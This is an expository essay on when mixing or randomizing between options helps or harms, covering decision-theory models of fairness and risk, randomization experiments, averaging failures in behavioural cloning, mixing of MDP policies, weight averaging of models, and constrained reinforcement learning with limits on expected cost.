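Having to prepare doesn't always make a lottery worse than both its parts. In *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, Ergin and Sarver (2015) discuss a student who must choose a house before learning which of two schools she will attend. Suppose the better school is worth 10 to her if she lives near it and 7 if she lives near the other, while the worse school is worth 6 if she lives near it and 1 if she doesn't. If a fair coin decides the school, a house near the better one gives her an average of 5.5 and a house near the worse one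 gives her 6.5, so she should choose the house near the worse school. The lottery is then worth 6.5, which is less than the 8 she would average if she knew the result first, but more than the 6 she would get if she were certain to attend the worse school. Having to prepare makes a lottery worse than both its parts only when the parts are close in value and being unprepared greatly reduces their value.

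The clinic has two ways to avoid the loss. If the system flips its coin before the order goes out and reports the result, the clinic gets 10 either way. If the clinic can stock both drugs for an extra cost of 2 or less, the flip is worth at least 8 and meets the standard. In both cases, the system prescribes each drug as often as before.

### Agents who dislike mixtures

Some agents behave like the clinic even though nobody sees them prepare for anything. In the theory of Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, an agent chooses her attitude to risk before the draw. Each attitude is a function φ that converts the utility x of an outcome into a new number, and the agent picks from a set Φ of them the one that suits the lottery best:

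V(lottery) = max over φ in Φ of E[φ(x)].

When there is no risk, the best attitude returns x, so the theory differs from ordinary expected utility only for lotteries. The formula has the same structure as the clinic's, with attitudes in place of drugs, and for the same reason a lottery can never be worth more than the average of its parts.

Sarver gives the example of a worker who can raise her chance of a promotion by working harder now. She will do more extra work to make a likely promotion certain than to raise a small chance of promotion by the same number of percentage points. He also cites research on insurance that pays out only half the time after a loss. People will typically pay much less than half of what they would pay for full insurance, which is hard to reconcile with expected utility.

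One special case of Sarver's theory is rank-dependent utility with an aversion to risk, the family of theories that includes Lara Buchak's. Take an agent who squares her chance of getting at least a given amount. She values a coin toss for 100 or nothing at (½)² × 100 = 25, the same as 25 for certain. Now let another fair coin decide between the two. She has a ¾ chance of at least 25 and a ¼ chance of 100, so the mixture is worth

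(¾)² × 25 + (¼)² × 75 = 18.75.

With a threshold of 20, she would accept either the sure amount or the toss on its own, but she would reject a coin flip between them. Unlike the clinic, she would not benefit from ordering different stock.

### Models that reward mixing

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal built a theory of social welfare in which tossing a coin to decide which of two people receives a good can be better than giving it outright to either. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* sets out the theory's assumptions. As in Harsanyi's theorem, individuals obey expected utility and the planner respects the Pareto principle, but two other conditions replace the independence axiom for the planner. Mixture symmetry requires that if she ranks two policies equally, she is indifferent to which side of a biased coin selects which policy. Preference for randomisation requires that if she ranks two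 policies equally and some person prefers one of them, she prefers tossing a fair coin to choosing either policy. Segal calls the coin "a natural compromise", because by the Pareto principle someone else must prefer the other policy.

These assumptions lead to a quadratic formula for welfare, in which uᵢ is the expected utility of person i:

W = Σ aᵢuᵢ² + Σ bᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σ cᵢuᵢ.

A simple case for two people is W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. Giving the kidney to Ann scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and so does giving it to Bob. A fair coin scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25. A coin biased three to one scores about 1.19 whichever of them it favours, as mixture symmetry requires. A fair coin that makes Ann and Bob both win or both lose also scores 1.25. The formula depends only on each person's expected utility, so it measures ex ante equality and ignores whether the results are equal.

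Geometric rationality, an idea of the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, also rejects independence. He considers an agent with several utility functions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They might belong to different people, or to one person's different concerns. The agent first works out the expected utility of a lottery under each function, and then takes the geometric mean of the results:

V(L) = G_U(E_L[U]),

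where E_L averages over the outcomes of the lottery L and G_U is the geometric mean over the utility functions, weighted by importance. With two equally important functions, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities. For the kidney, an outright gift scores √(1 × 0) = 0 and a fair coin √(½ × ½) = ½. Preferences of this kind are always convex, so they never make a mixture worse than both parts.

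Garrabrant illustrates the violation of independence using a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing a city. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, the couple would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would much prefer that to either city, while Alice finds California about as good as Boston. They plan to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story.

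| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.470 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.460 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta when the same chance of California is added to each option. This reversal violates the independence axiom. They reason that the chance of California already benefits Bob a lot, so if they don't get California, Alice should get her preferred city, Atlanta.

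### An impossibility result

A planner might want both equal chances and equal results. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show what she would have to give up. They consider someone with a stake in the outcome, such as Ann, who ranks lotteries over money for herself and Bob.

Suppose Ann would choose $8 for herself and $5 for Bob over $7 each. Now suppose she gets $1,000 and Bob gets nothing if a coin lands heads, and she can decide only what happens on tails. She may now prefer $7 each on tails, to make up for Bob's bad luck on heads. Even this fairly weak concern for Bob's chances violates independence, because the heads result is the same whichever she chooses. Fudenberg and Levine find that five leading economic models of fairness can't represent this concern if we extend them to lotteries by expected utility.

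Dropping independence isn't enough to secure both kinds of fairness. Suppose Ann's preferences are transitive and have three further properties:

1. For some amounts, she prefers a coin that makes her and Bob lucky together to one that makes exactly one of them lucky.
2. Her ranking of gambles on her own money doesn't depend on which side of the coin is lucky for Bob.
3. She doesn't care which result the coin's maker calls heads.

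No preferences can have all three properties. Suppose Bob gets 0 on heads and 1 on tails. By the first property, taking 0 and 1 as the amounts in question, Ann would rather get 0 on heads and 1 on tails than the reverse, because then she and Bob win together. Now swap Bob's results, so that he gets 1 on heads and 0 on tails. By the second property, Ann must still prefer 0 on heads and 1 on tails, but now exactly one of them wins, so she prefers opposite luck to shared luck. These are the same two lotteries as before with heads and tails relabelled, so by the third property she must still prefer shared luck, which is a contradiction.

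Fudenberg and Levine also give a formula that keeps both kinds of fairness by giving up the second property. If U(m, y) measures Ann's satisfaction with m for herself and y for Bob, less a penalty for inequality, then

V = γE[U(m, y)] + (1−γ)U(E[m], E[y]).

The first part penalises unequal results, and the second penalises unequal expectations. Suppose γ is ½, and Ann loses 0.6 for each unit Bob is ahead of her and 0.2 for each unit she is ahead of him. Shared luck then scores 0.5 and opposite luck scores 0.3. An agent using this formula could not rank gambles on her own money without knowing how Bob would do in each case.

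### Why not toss again?

According to Segal, Harsanyi's reply to planners who use a coin to make a hard choice easier was that they don't have to follow the result. Peter Hammond similarly objected to Diamond that a planner who likes the toss should keep repeating it.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace this objection to two assumptions. Consequentialism here requires that a choice depend only on what could still happen. Reduction requires an agent to rank a plan exactly as she ranks the single lottery it amounts to. A planner who likes the coin and satisfies reduction will plan to toss it once and accept the result. If she also satisfies consequentialism, she will ignore the toss once it is over and want to toss again. She is then dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she fails to carry out her own plan.

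How much trouble this causes depends on what kind of agent she is. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, so she would keep tossing. A sophisticated agent foresees what she will want later and plans around it. A resolute agent keeps to the plan she made at the start.

The best-known resolute agent is the mother in Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) retells her story. She has one treat and two children, Abby and Ben, and would rather flip a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Abby wins the flip. Ben points out that, by his mother's own preferences, another flip would be better than giving Abby the treat. She refuses, saying, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

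Her answer, like Epstein and Segal's reply to Hammond, rejects consequentialism, because it counts a chance that Ben has already had. Bradley and Stefánsson defend this sort of answer, arguing that a concern for how chances are distributed can justify dropping consequentialism or reduction, but Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a chapter against resolute choice. The dispute is over whether a past chance can be a reason now. In the mother's case it plausibly can, because she owed Ben the chance. A gambler who stuck to a plan only because she had once made it would have a weaker case.

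A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, although together they leave her worse off for certain. Garrabrant's couple seem vulnerable to one. Suppose they choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, Bob doesn't get the job, and someone offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. They prefer Boston when those are the only two cities, so it seems they should pay to undo a choice they made freely. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they still count the possibility in which Bob got the job, and that possibility was their reason for choosing Atlanta. Garrabrant would say the same if they had never discussed a fallback before learning that Bob didn't get the job, because they could ask what they would have planned.

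This protects the couple from the trader, but it requires more of them than the mother's reply requires of her. Ben actually got his coin flip, whereas the couple may have to keep to a plan they never made. When the job falls through, Bob moves to his least favourite city, all because of a life in California that he will not have.

Agents who like mixtures and agents who are hurt by them also value information differently. The clinic would pay up to 5 to learn the result of the flip before ordering. A planner who values equal chances may prefer not to learn who would win, since she could then no longer give both people a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson note that preferences like hers are often criticized for this aversion to information.

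### What people do when half the tickets are out

In laboratory experiments with 702 subjects, Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people behave like Machina's mother. Each task involved two poor Kenyan families and 20 lottery tickets, one of which would win a family $10. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets between the families, and the subject divided the other ten.

Suppose the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B. Most subjects evened out the totals, here by giving two to A and eight to B. In some tasks they then learned, unexpectedly, that the winning ticket was one of their own ten, and they could change their division. Someone who wanted equal chances from the start would keep it, because the computer's ten tickets, which could no longer win, still counted toward the equal totals. Someone who considered only the remaining tickets would switch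 to five each.

Subjects who had previously seen only tasks set before the draw revised 68.3% of their choices. Across the four main versions of the experiment, the most common pattern, in 44.3% of cases, was to equalise the totals first and then switch to an equal split of the live tickets. Subjects equalised the totals and kept to that division, as Machina's mother would, in only 17.2% of cases. Switching makes the overall chances unequal, which is worse by the subjects' original standard. In the example, A has an 80% chance if one of the computer's tickets wins and, after the switch, a 50% chance otherwise, so its overall chance is 65%.

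To find out whether subjects regretted this inconsistency or didn't see it as one, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 people choose in advance whether to keep the option of revising. The subjects gave it up in 40.6% of cases, kept it in 30.2%, and were indifferent in the rest. But the people who gave it up mostly didn't need to do so to stay consistent. Those who had earlier made the typical switch at both opportunities kept the option in over half of their choices and gave it up in only 17%. Those who had never revised gave it up in over 65%, perhaps to save themselves the trouble of confirming their choice twice.

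In another version, subjects had to write instructions for each case in advance, and many again asked for an equal split of the tickets that could still win. Some explained their revisions by saying they had used the same logic as before. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule of dividing equally whatever is still undecided.

The rule is consistent, but a planner who follows it cannot promise anyone the chances she announced at the start. The experiment doesn't show that people would take the treat away from Abby, though, because no family had won yet when subjects revised their choices.

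### How many people choose to mix

People also mix when nobody else is affected. *Stable Randomization*, by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, reports an experiment in which 84 subjects faced the same choice 20 times on one screen, knowing that at most one of the 20 would count for payment. Some choices were between a risky bet and a sure $15. Others were between two bets on the same prizes, one with better odds, so picking the other even once was a mistake. Subjects also played two kinds of simple game, one against opponents whose past moves they knew and one against other people in the room. The researchers counted someone as mixing if they chose the same option fewer than 18 times out of 20. By this measure, 52% mixed in all four settings and 17% in none.

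The belief that a bet that has just won is due to lose does not explain the mixing, because a new group, who knew that a single draw would decide all 20 bets, mixed about as often. Another group made their choices one at a time, learning after each whether it was the one that counted. Mixing between the better and the worse bet fell from 64% to 41%, and stayed low when these subjects returned to the original format, so for some people mixing had been a mistake. Mixing between the risky bet and the sure $15 did not fall significantly. A wish to please the researchers does not explain the mixing either, because an online group who read in bold red type that choosing the same bet every time would do the researchers a favour mixed as much as a group who hadn't read it.

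Someone who strictly prefers to mix has convex preferences over the bets involved, and she cannot be maximising expected utility. She doesn't fit Sarver's theory either, because an agent who dislikes mixtures never gains by making one. Agranov and colleagues found that a model with a direct bonus for mixing, like the first row of the table of three agents, fits the choices reasonably well, but they admit it is unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that people mix because they like to.

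A preference for mixing can cost money. When one bet was better than the other, subjects who mixed could expect to earn $17.14, and the others $18.35. The preference also gives no moral reason to hold a lottery between patients, because these subjects were dividing up their own bets and had no claims to satisfy and no one to treat fairly.

### When the options cannot be ranked

So far, V has given every option a number. But some preferences are incomplete, meaning that an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for quite different reasons and always wants more of both. If you offer her four matchsticks for two marbles, she has no preference either way. She isn't indifferent, because a fifth matchstick would then make her prefer the trade, and it doesn't. The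 same is true if you offer her four marbles for two matchsticks.

Now suppose Mira is offered a coin flip between these two trades. On average, she gains one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a certain gain. This seems a good reason to prefer the flip to keeping what she has. But she prefers neither prize to what she has, and she doesn't like coin flips for their own sake, so it is hard to see why she would prefer the flip. Lederman calls the principle behind this doubt Negative Dominance: if someone prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

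Lederman's puzzle arises even if we deny that Mira should go by averages when two goods are at stake. He reaches the same conclusion from the much weaker assumptions that she goes by averages when a gamble varies in only one good and that she obeys independence. The table shows his argument, with each result of a four-sided die written as (matchsticks, marbles).

| Die | First gamble | Improved gamble | Coin flip |
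|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −2) |
| 2 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4) |

The first gamble combines an even bet of four matchsticks with an even bet of four marbles. Each bet is exactly as good as doing nothing, so by independence the combination is too. The improved gamble adds four matchsticks to the second result and four marbles to the fourth, so Mira prefers it to doing nothing. Its first two results differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). Its last two differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). By independence again, the improved gamble is exactly as good as the coin flip between these two averages, so she must prefer the flip to doing nothing.

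Lederman considers three responses. The first is to reject Negative Dominance, for example by representing Mira with a set of utility functions and letting her prefer one option to another only when it has higher utility on every function. Suppose a marble is worth anything from a third of a matchstick to three matchsticks. At a third, the trade that gives up matchsticks is bad. At three, the trade that gives up marbles is bad. The flip is good at every rate, so she prefers to take it, but she doesn't prefer to make either trade. Lederman isn't completely satisfied with this approach. He also develops a second, which rejects independence instead, but has doubts about that too. The third, a last resort, is to deny that rational preferences can be incomplete. The same argument applies to anyone who thinks that achievement and happiness both make a life better but that some lives with more of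 one and less of the other cannot be ranked.

The puzzle also works in reverse. Suppose the coin decides whether Mira loses four matchsticks and gains two marbles, or loses four marbles and gains two matchsticks. Because she values each good at a steady rate, these are the same comparisons as before with the sides exchanged, so neither trade is worse for her than what she has. Both are therefore acceptable, if acceptable means no worse than what she has. Yet the flip loses her a marble and a matchstick on average, and by the same argument she must reject it. Similarly, in the hospital case, either the doctors or the patients supported each protocol, but neither group supported the coin flip. Someone who keeps Negative Dominance can say that Mira may take the flip, but then she may accept a gamble that she expects to leave her with less of everything she cares about.

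## Averaged actions and choices redrawn at every step

A coin flip between Mira's two trades still picks one of them, but a system that averages two actions carries out neither. Suppose a self-driving car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. It can steer to −1 and pass on the left, or to +1 and pass on the right. Both are safe, but their average, 0, steers the car into the obstacle.

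A common training method leads the car to average its options, though no engineer would tell it to. In imitation learning, a machine learns from recordings of people doing a task. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict what the driver did from what she saw. The model often outputs a single number, and training penalises the square of the difference between that number and the driver's action.

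If half the drivers went left and half went right, a model that outputs a has an average squared error of

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

The mean squared error is 2 if the model picks either side and 1 if it outputs 0, so training pushes the model towards 0, an action that no driver took. The mean of the recorded actions always minimises squared error, so if 70% of the drivers had gone right, the model would output 0.4, which may still steer the car into the obstacle.

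*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the smallest error such a model can reach into the variance within each kind of action and the variance between kinds. If drivers on each side differ from one another by a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance within each side is 0.01 and the variance between sides is 1. More recordings of the same situation would not reduce either one. *ABC* (2022) reports a test with almost the same numbers, in which the demonstrated actions clustered around −1 and +1 and behavioural cloning gave −0.07.

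The midpoint can also fail when there is no obstacle. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, mention robot arms that can reach the same point in more than one posture. Take an arm with two one-metre segments that has to touch a point one metre across and one metre up from its base. It can lay the first segment flat and bend the second up by 90°, or raise the first upright and bend the second down by 90°. Averaging the joint angles gives a straight arm at 45°, whose tip overshoots the target by about 60 centimetres.

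### Sampling one action instead

The usual remedy is a model that can represent several distinct actions and draw one. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) replaced the single prediction with a mixture of bell curves, each of which can be centred on a different action. Another approach scores every possible action and searches for one with a good score, so left and right can both score high while the centre scores low. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) applies this approach to driving.

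The best-known method is *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Its model refines random noise into a sequence of actions in many small steps, and different noise can lead to different actions. Across 15 tasks, it improved on the best earlier methods by 46.9% on average. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. The diffusion model used both routes about equally, while two other methods favoured one side.

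Sampling doesn't get rid of the midpoint completely. Many of these models amount to a continuous function from a random input to an action. If some inputs give −1 and others give +1, then some input in between must give 0. Suppose the obstacle covers everything from −0.5 to 0.5, and the car draws a number from the standard bell curve, multiplies it by k, and cuts off the result at −1 and +1. The car crashes 38% of the time with k = 1 and still 4% of the time with k = 10.

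Datres and colleagues prove more generally that the gentler the function, the fewer widely separated actions it can produce with any given probability. In their four simulated navigation tasks, a model trained on squared error followed the invalid average path every time and never succeeded. Sampling models found almost all the valid routes, but on the two tasks with 16 routes they succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time. One sampling model had learned steep functions on the two easier tasks and gentle ones on these two, as the theory would suggest, although having 16 routes to learn could also explain some of the failures.

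### How often averaging does harm

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation-learning models that sample an action with models that predict a single one, using the same network designs on 28 standard benchmarks. The two kinds did about equally well on most tasks, and sampling had a clear advantage only on a few that demand high precision. This suggests that averaging is not the main problem in imitation learning, since sampling should otherwise have done much better.

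Pan and colleagues also had a sampling model draw 64 actions at each decision and carry out their average. This would fail badly if the draws were split between left and right. On the T-shaped block, success fell only from 97% to 95%, and on a harder task involving precise insertion, it fell from 80% to 76%. Even with the robot placed where both routes round the block were equally good, the sampled paths all went to one side. Chi and colleagues had seen both routes in this task, so a model that can represent two routes will not necessarily learn both.

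Pan and colleagues suggest that the recordings rarely conflict. Each observation contains so much detail that two people almost never face exactly the same one, so a model can learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one without any randomness. Datres and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting the distinct courses of action people took in similar situations. They found an average of between 1.0 and about 1.2 in five standard benchmarks.

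Averaging does cause failures when there is a real choice between actions. Datres and colleagues recorded demonstrations for a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. The model trained on squared error averaged the two and failed every time. One of the sampling models learned only one grasp and still succeeded 85% of the time. The robot needed only one valid grasp, so it did not matter much whether it could also perform the other. *MARS Policy* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model keeps several actions available at ambiguous decision points and predicts a single action elsewhere.

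### Drawing again at every step

A car that only ever draws valid actions can still crash if it draws too often. Suppose it takes five steps to pass the obstacle, and at each step it draws left or right with equal chances. The probability that it stays on one side throughout is

2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16.

In the other 15 of 16 cases, it tries to change sides while the obstacle is in the way. If it drew once and kept to the result for all five steps, it would pass safely every time.

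Chi and colleagues saw this problem with the T-shaped block. The model from *Behavior Transformers* did not keep to one route, and they attribute this to the model drawing each action separately. Their own model draws a whole sequence of actions at once and carries out part of it before drawing again. Carrying out eight steps at a time worked best for most tasks, because the robot reacted too slowly with longer sequences.

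Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot model since 2023 has worked in such "action chunks". They tested whether chunks help by keeping a robot on one course. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose each action from the latest observation succeeded 68.9% of the time, and one that used chunks succeeded 89.2% of the time. But a policy that made a new prediction at every step from a slightly older observation succeeded 94.0% of the time, so drawing once for several steps was unnecessary on these tasks.

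This result does not show that redrawing is safe for the car, because the models that Lazzati and colleagues trained rarely had two clearly different actions to alternate between. Even so, when the robot made 50 to 60 decisions a second, the policy using older observations no longer kept up, and grouping actions into blocks of five helped considerably.

In some recordings, a person opening a drawer pauses at the handle before pulling, and nothing visible changes during the pause. A model given only the current observation has no record of how long it has waited. Suppose the person always waits ten steps and then pulls. Ten out of every eleven actions recorded at the handle are then "wait", so a model that matches these proportions pulls with probability 1/11 at each step. Its average wait is also ten steps, but it pulls immediately 9% of the time and waits at least twenty steps 15% of the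 time.

### Two optimal policies with a bad mixture

We can reduce the car's problem to two choices. The car steers left or right, then chooses again once it is beside the obstacle. Switching sides at the second choice causes a collision. A safe pass is worth 1 and a collision 0. The policy Left always steers left, and the policy Right always steers right. Both are worth 1, so both are optimal. The table shows what happens if the car flips a fair coin between them at each choice.

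| First choice | Second choice | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | ¼ | 1 |
| Left | Right | ¼ | 0 |
| Right | Left | ¼ | 0 |
| Right | Right | ¼ | 1 |

The mixture is worth only ½. More generally, if x is the chance of steering left at the first choice and y is the chance at the second, the value is

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

The proof that mixing is harmless works only if the value is linear in the probabilities, but this formula multiplies them together. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that such products are normal when an agent makes several decisions in a row. As a result, the set of optimal policies may not be convex.

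The mixture fails because each policy chooses a bad action in a situation it never reaches on its own. Right would steer a car that is already on the left straight into the obstacle. This does no harm as long as Right makes both choices. Someone who tested each policy separately, on the drives it produces, would find no fault with either.

Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal from every starting point, including those it would never reach by itself. For the car, such a policy steers either way at first and then stays on that side. Uniformly optimal policies are safe to mix at every step, because they choose only among the best actions in each situation. The guarantee for ordinary optimal policies in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* does not cover the car's problem, because neither policy, followed alone, ever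 reaches the situation in which it would choose a bad action.

### What each kind of mixing preserves

When an agent draws one policy for the whole episode, how often it expects to take each action in each state is the weighted average of the frequencies under the separate policies, as *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes. This is why expected rewards average as well: Grand-Clément shows that total expected reward depends linearly on these frequencies. If μ(s,a) is the frequency of action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking it, then

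R = Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a).

A single draw also averages the probabilities of complete sequences. Drawing once between Left and Right gives left-left half the time and right-right the other half.

Choosing between the behaviours at random at every step averages only their action probabilities within each state. Those probabilities also affect which states the agent reaches next, so its total reward and how often it visits each state may not be the average of what the original behaviours produce.

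A policy that draws at every step can still reproduce the frequencies of a single draw if it uses the right probabilities:

π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_b μ(s,b).

The formula weights each policy's actions in a state by how often that policy reaches that state. When the car is beside the obstacle on the left, only Left could have brought it there, so Left's actions get all the weight. The resulting policy therefore picks a side by coin flip at the first choice and then stays on that side.

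This works for the car because the state records which side it is on. Suppose instead that a patient should get drug A on both days of a two-day treatment or drug B on both days, and the state records only the day. Drawing once per patient gives each drug to half the patients on each day. The formula reproduces those proportions by flipping a new coin every morning, so half the patients get one dose of each drug. If that combination is harmful, the state has to include the previous day's drug.

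Drawing once also sacrifices very little flexibility. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, study a broad class of problems in which every episode eventually ends. They prove that if we judge policies by their expected results on d measures, one draw among at most d + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy. A hospital concerned with recovery and cost would need at most three. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, note that a deterministic policy can fall short when there is a limit on expected cost. In the problems Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau study, however, the agent can do any randomising it needs before the episode begins.

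### When both camps reject the midpoint

When people disagree about values, meeting in the middle can produce a result that neither side accepts. Suppose two camps share a content filter with a strictness setting from 0 to 10. One camp wants 0 but accepts anything up to 2, and the other wants 10 but accepts anything down to 8, so both reject the average, 5.

A planner might nevertheless choose 5 by minimising the camps' total squared distance from what they want, which at a setting of x is

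x² + (10 − x)².

The total is 100 at either end and 50 in the middle. The same calculation steered the car into the obstacle. Other ways of measuring the loss give different answers.

| Each camp's loss | Total at 0 or at 10 | Total at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the distance | 100 | 50 |
| Distance | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of the distance | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 if the distance is more than 2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2 |

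A coin flip between 0 and 10 has the same expected total as choosing either one outright. The midpoint is therefore better than the coin flip in the first row, equal to it in the second, and worse in the last two.

With squared loss, each step away from a camp's ideal hurts it more than the one before. Moving the setting from 0 to 1 raises the first camp's loss by 1 and lowers the second camp's by 19. In the last row, a camp that has already lost what it wanted gains nothing from a somewhat closer setting. Compromise is defensible when the camp further from its ideal gains more from each step than the other camp loses. That is often plausible for something like room temperature, but not for which side of the road to drive on.

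Whether the camps resemble the first row or the last depends on their actual preferences, and a planner who uses squared loss for mathematical convenience assumes an answer without checking. The simplest check is to ask each camp whether it would accept 5. If each tolerated a deviation of 5 instead of 2, both would say yes, and the midpoint would be the only setting acceptable to everyone.

### Averaging the weights of two models

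Developers sometimes merge language models. The simplest way to merge two is to average each weight (a number that training adjusts) across them. The merged model's behaviour does not have to lie between theirs. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged when a = b = 1, and also when a = b = −1. These two models behave identically, but averaging their weights gives a = b = 0, so the merged model always outputs 0.

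Researchers have generally found that merging two models works best when both began as copies of the same trained model and then received further training separately. The merged model often does about as well as the originals, and occasionally better. Networks trained from different random starting points usually merge badly unless someone first matches up their corresponding parts. Merging can also weaken safety training, such as a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, so developers who have approved two models still need to test the merged one.

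## Limits that hold on average and fail in the single case

Developers who test a model often report an average, such as its mean cost per run. A lottery can meet a limit on that average, like the hospital's threshold of 75, even if it contains an unacceptable policy.

The standard setting is a constrained decision problem. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most some limit d:

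maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d.

Suppose an agent has two policies and must keep its expected cost at or below 0.1. The safe policy has zero reward and zero cost, while the risky one always has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. If the agent follows the risky policy with probability p, its expected reward is 10p and its expected cost is p, so it can raise p to 0.1.

| | Reward | Cost | Within the limit of 0.1? |
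|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Risky policy | 10 | 1 | No |
| 10% lottery, on average | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |

The average cost meets the limit of 0.1, but nine runs in ten cost nothing and the other costs 1, ten times the limit. This is harmless if the cost is money and the budget covers a year of runs, because the cheap runs offset the expensive ones. An injury can't be offset this way, because the person hurt is no better off when others escape injury.

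### Why a limit can call for chance

Without a limit, an agent that maximises expected reward never needs a lottery. With a limit of 0.1, the safe policy uses none of the allowance, the risky policy exceeds it, and only a lottery between the two uses exactly 0.1. The agent rarely needs much randomness. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an optimal policy under L limits of this kind randomises in at most L states. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a similar result for a single limit, where the agent needs at most one more action than a deterministic policy uses.

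The timing of the agent's draw can matter a great deal. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can either wait or try to reach a goal. With one choice of the paper's numbers, a try changes nothing 90% of the time, succeeds 9% of the time and ends in a crash 1% of the time. Suppose the chance of ever crashing must not exceed 9%. If the system tries with any fixed probability above zero at each step, it will eventually either succeed or crash, and its chance of crashing is 10%. Among policies that keep this probability fixed, only never trying meets the limit.

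Suppose the system draws once at the start, with a 90% chance of trying until something happens and a 10% chance of waiting forever. It then crashes with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% and succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Omidi and colleagues prove that in other cases the gain from such a lottery can be arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

If the draw favours trying, the chance of a crash is 10%, so this lottery also contains a policy that breaks the limit. But a system that can count its attempts doesn't need the lottery. If it tries 21 times and then stops, it crashes with probability 8.9% and succeeds with probability 80.2%. Its chance of success is less than one percentage point below the lottery's, and no draw can put it over the limit.

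Deterministic policies like this one are harder to find in general. Computers can find the best stochastic policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, wants deterministic policies because a stochastic policy that only has to meet its limit on average might make a self-driving car change lanes at random or run out of fuel. McMahan's algorithm avoids the difficulty by finding a policy that is as close to the best as the user asks.

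### Limits on every run

McMahan's algorithm also handles two stricter kinds of limit. An almost-sure limit applies to the total cost of every possible run, and an anytime limit applies to the running total at every moment. Suppose a lorry sets out with 50 litres of fuel and needs 60 to reach a station where it will take on 20. Its net use over the trip would be 40 litres, which an almost-sure limit of 50 allows. An anytime limit of 50 forbids the trip, because the lorry would run out of fuel before it reached the station.

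Under an almost-sure limit, the 10% lottery breaks the limit, so the agent is left with the safe policy and a reward of 0. Choosing at random can no longer raise the expected reward. An agent could make all its random draws before a run begins, and each set of draws would turn its policy into a deterministic one. If every possible run has to meet the limit, each of these deterministic policies has to meet it too. The agent's expected reward is an average of theirs, so the best of them would do at least as well.

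Research on "episode-wise" safety may sound as if it imposes this kind of limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for learning in very large problems while meeting a limit in every episode, with high probability. The agent starts with one policy it knows is safe by a margin. It uses this policy when its estimates are too uncertain, and otherwise chooses a policy using optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of safety. The number of episodes in which it is too uncertain about the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

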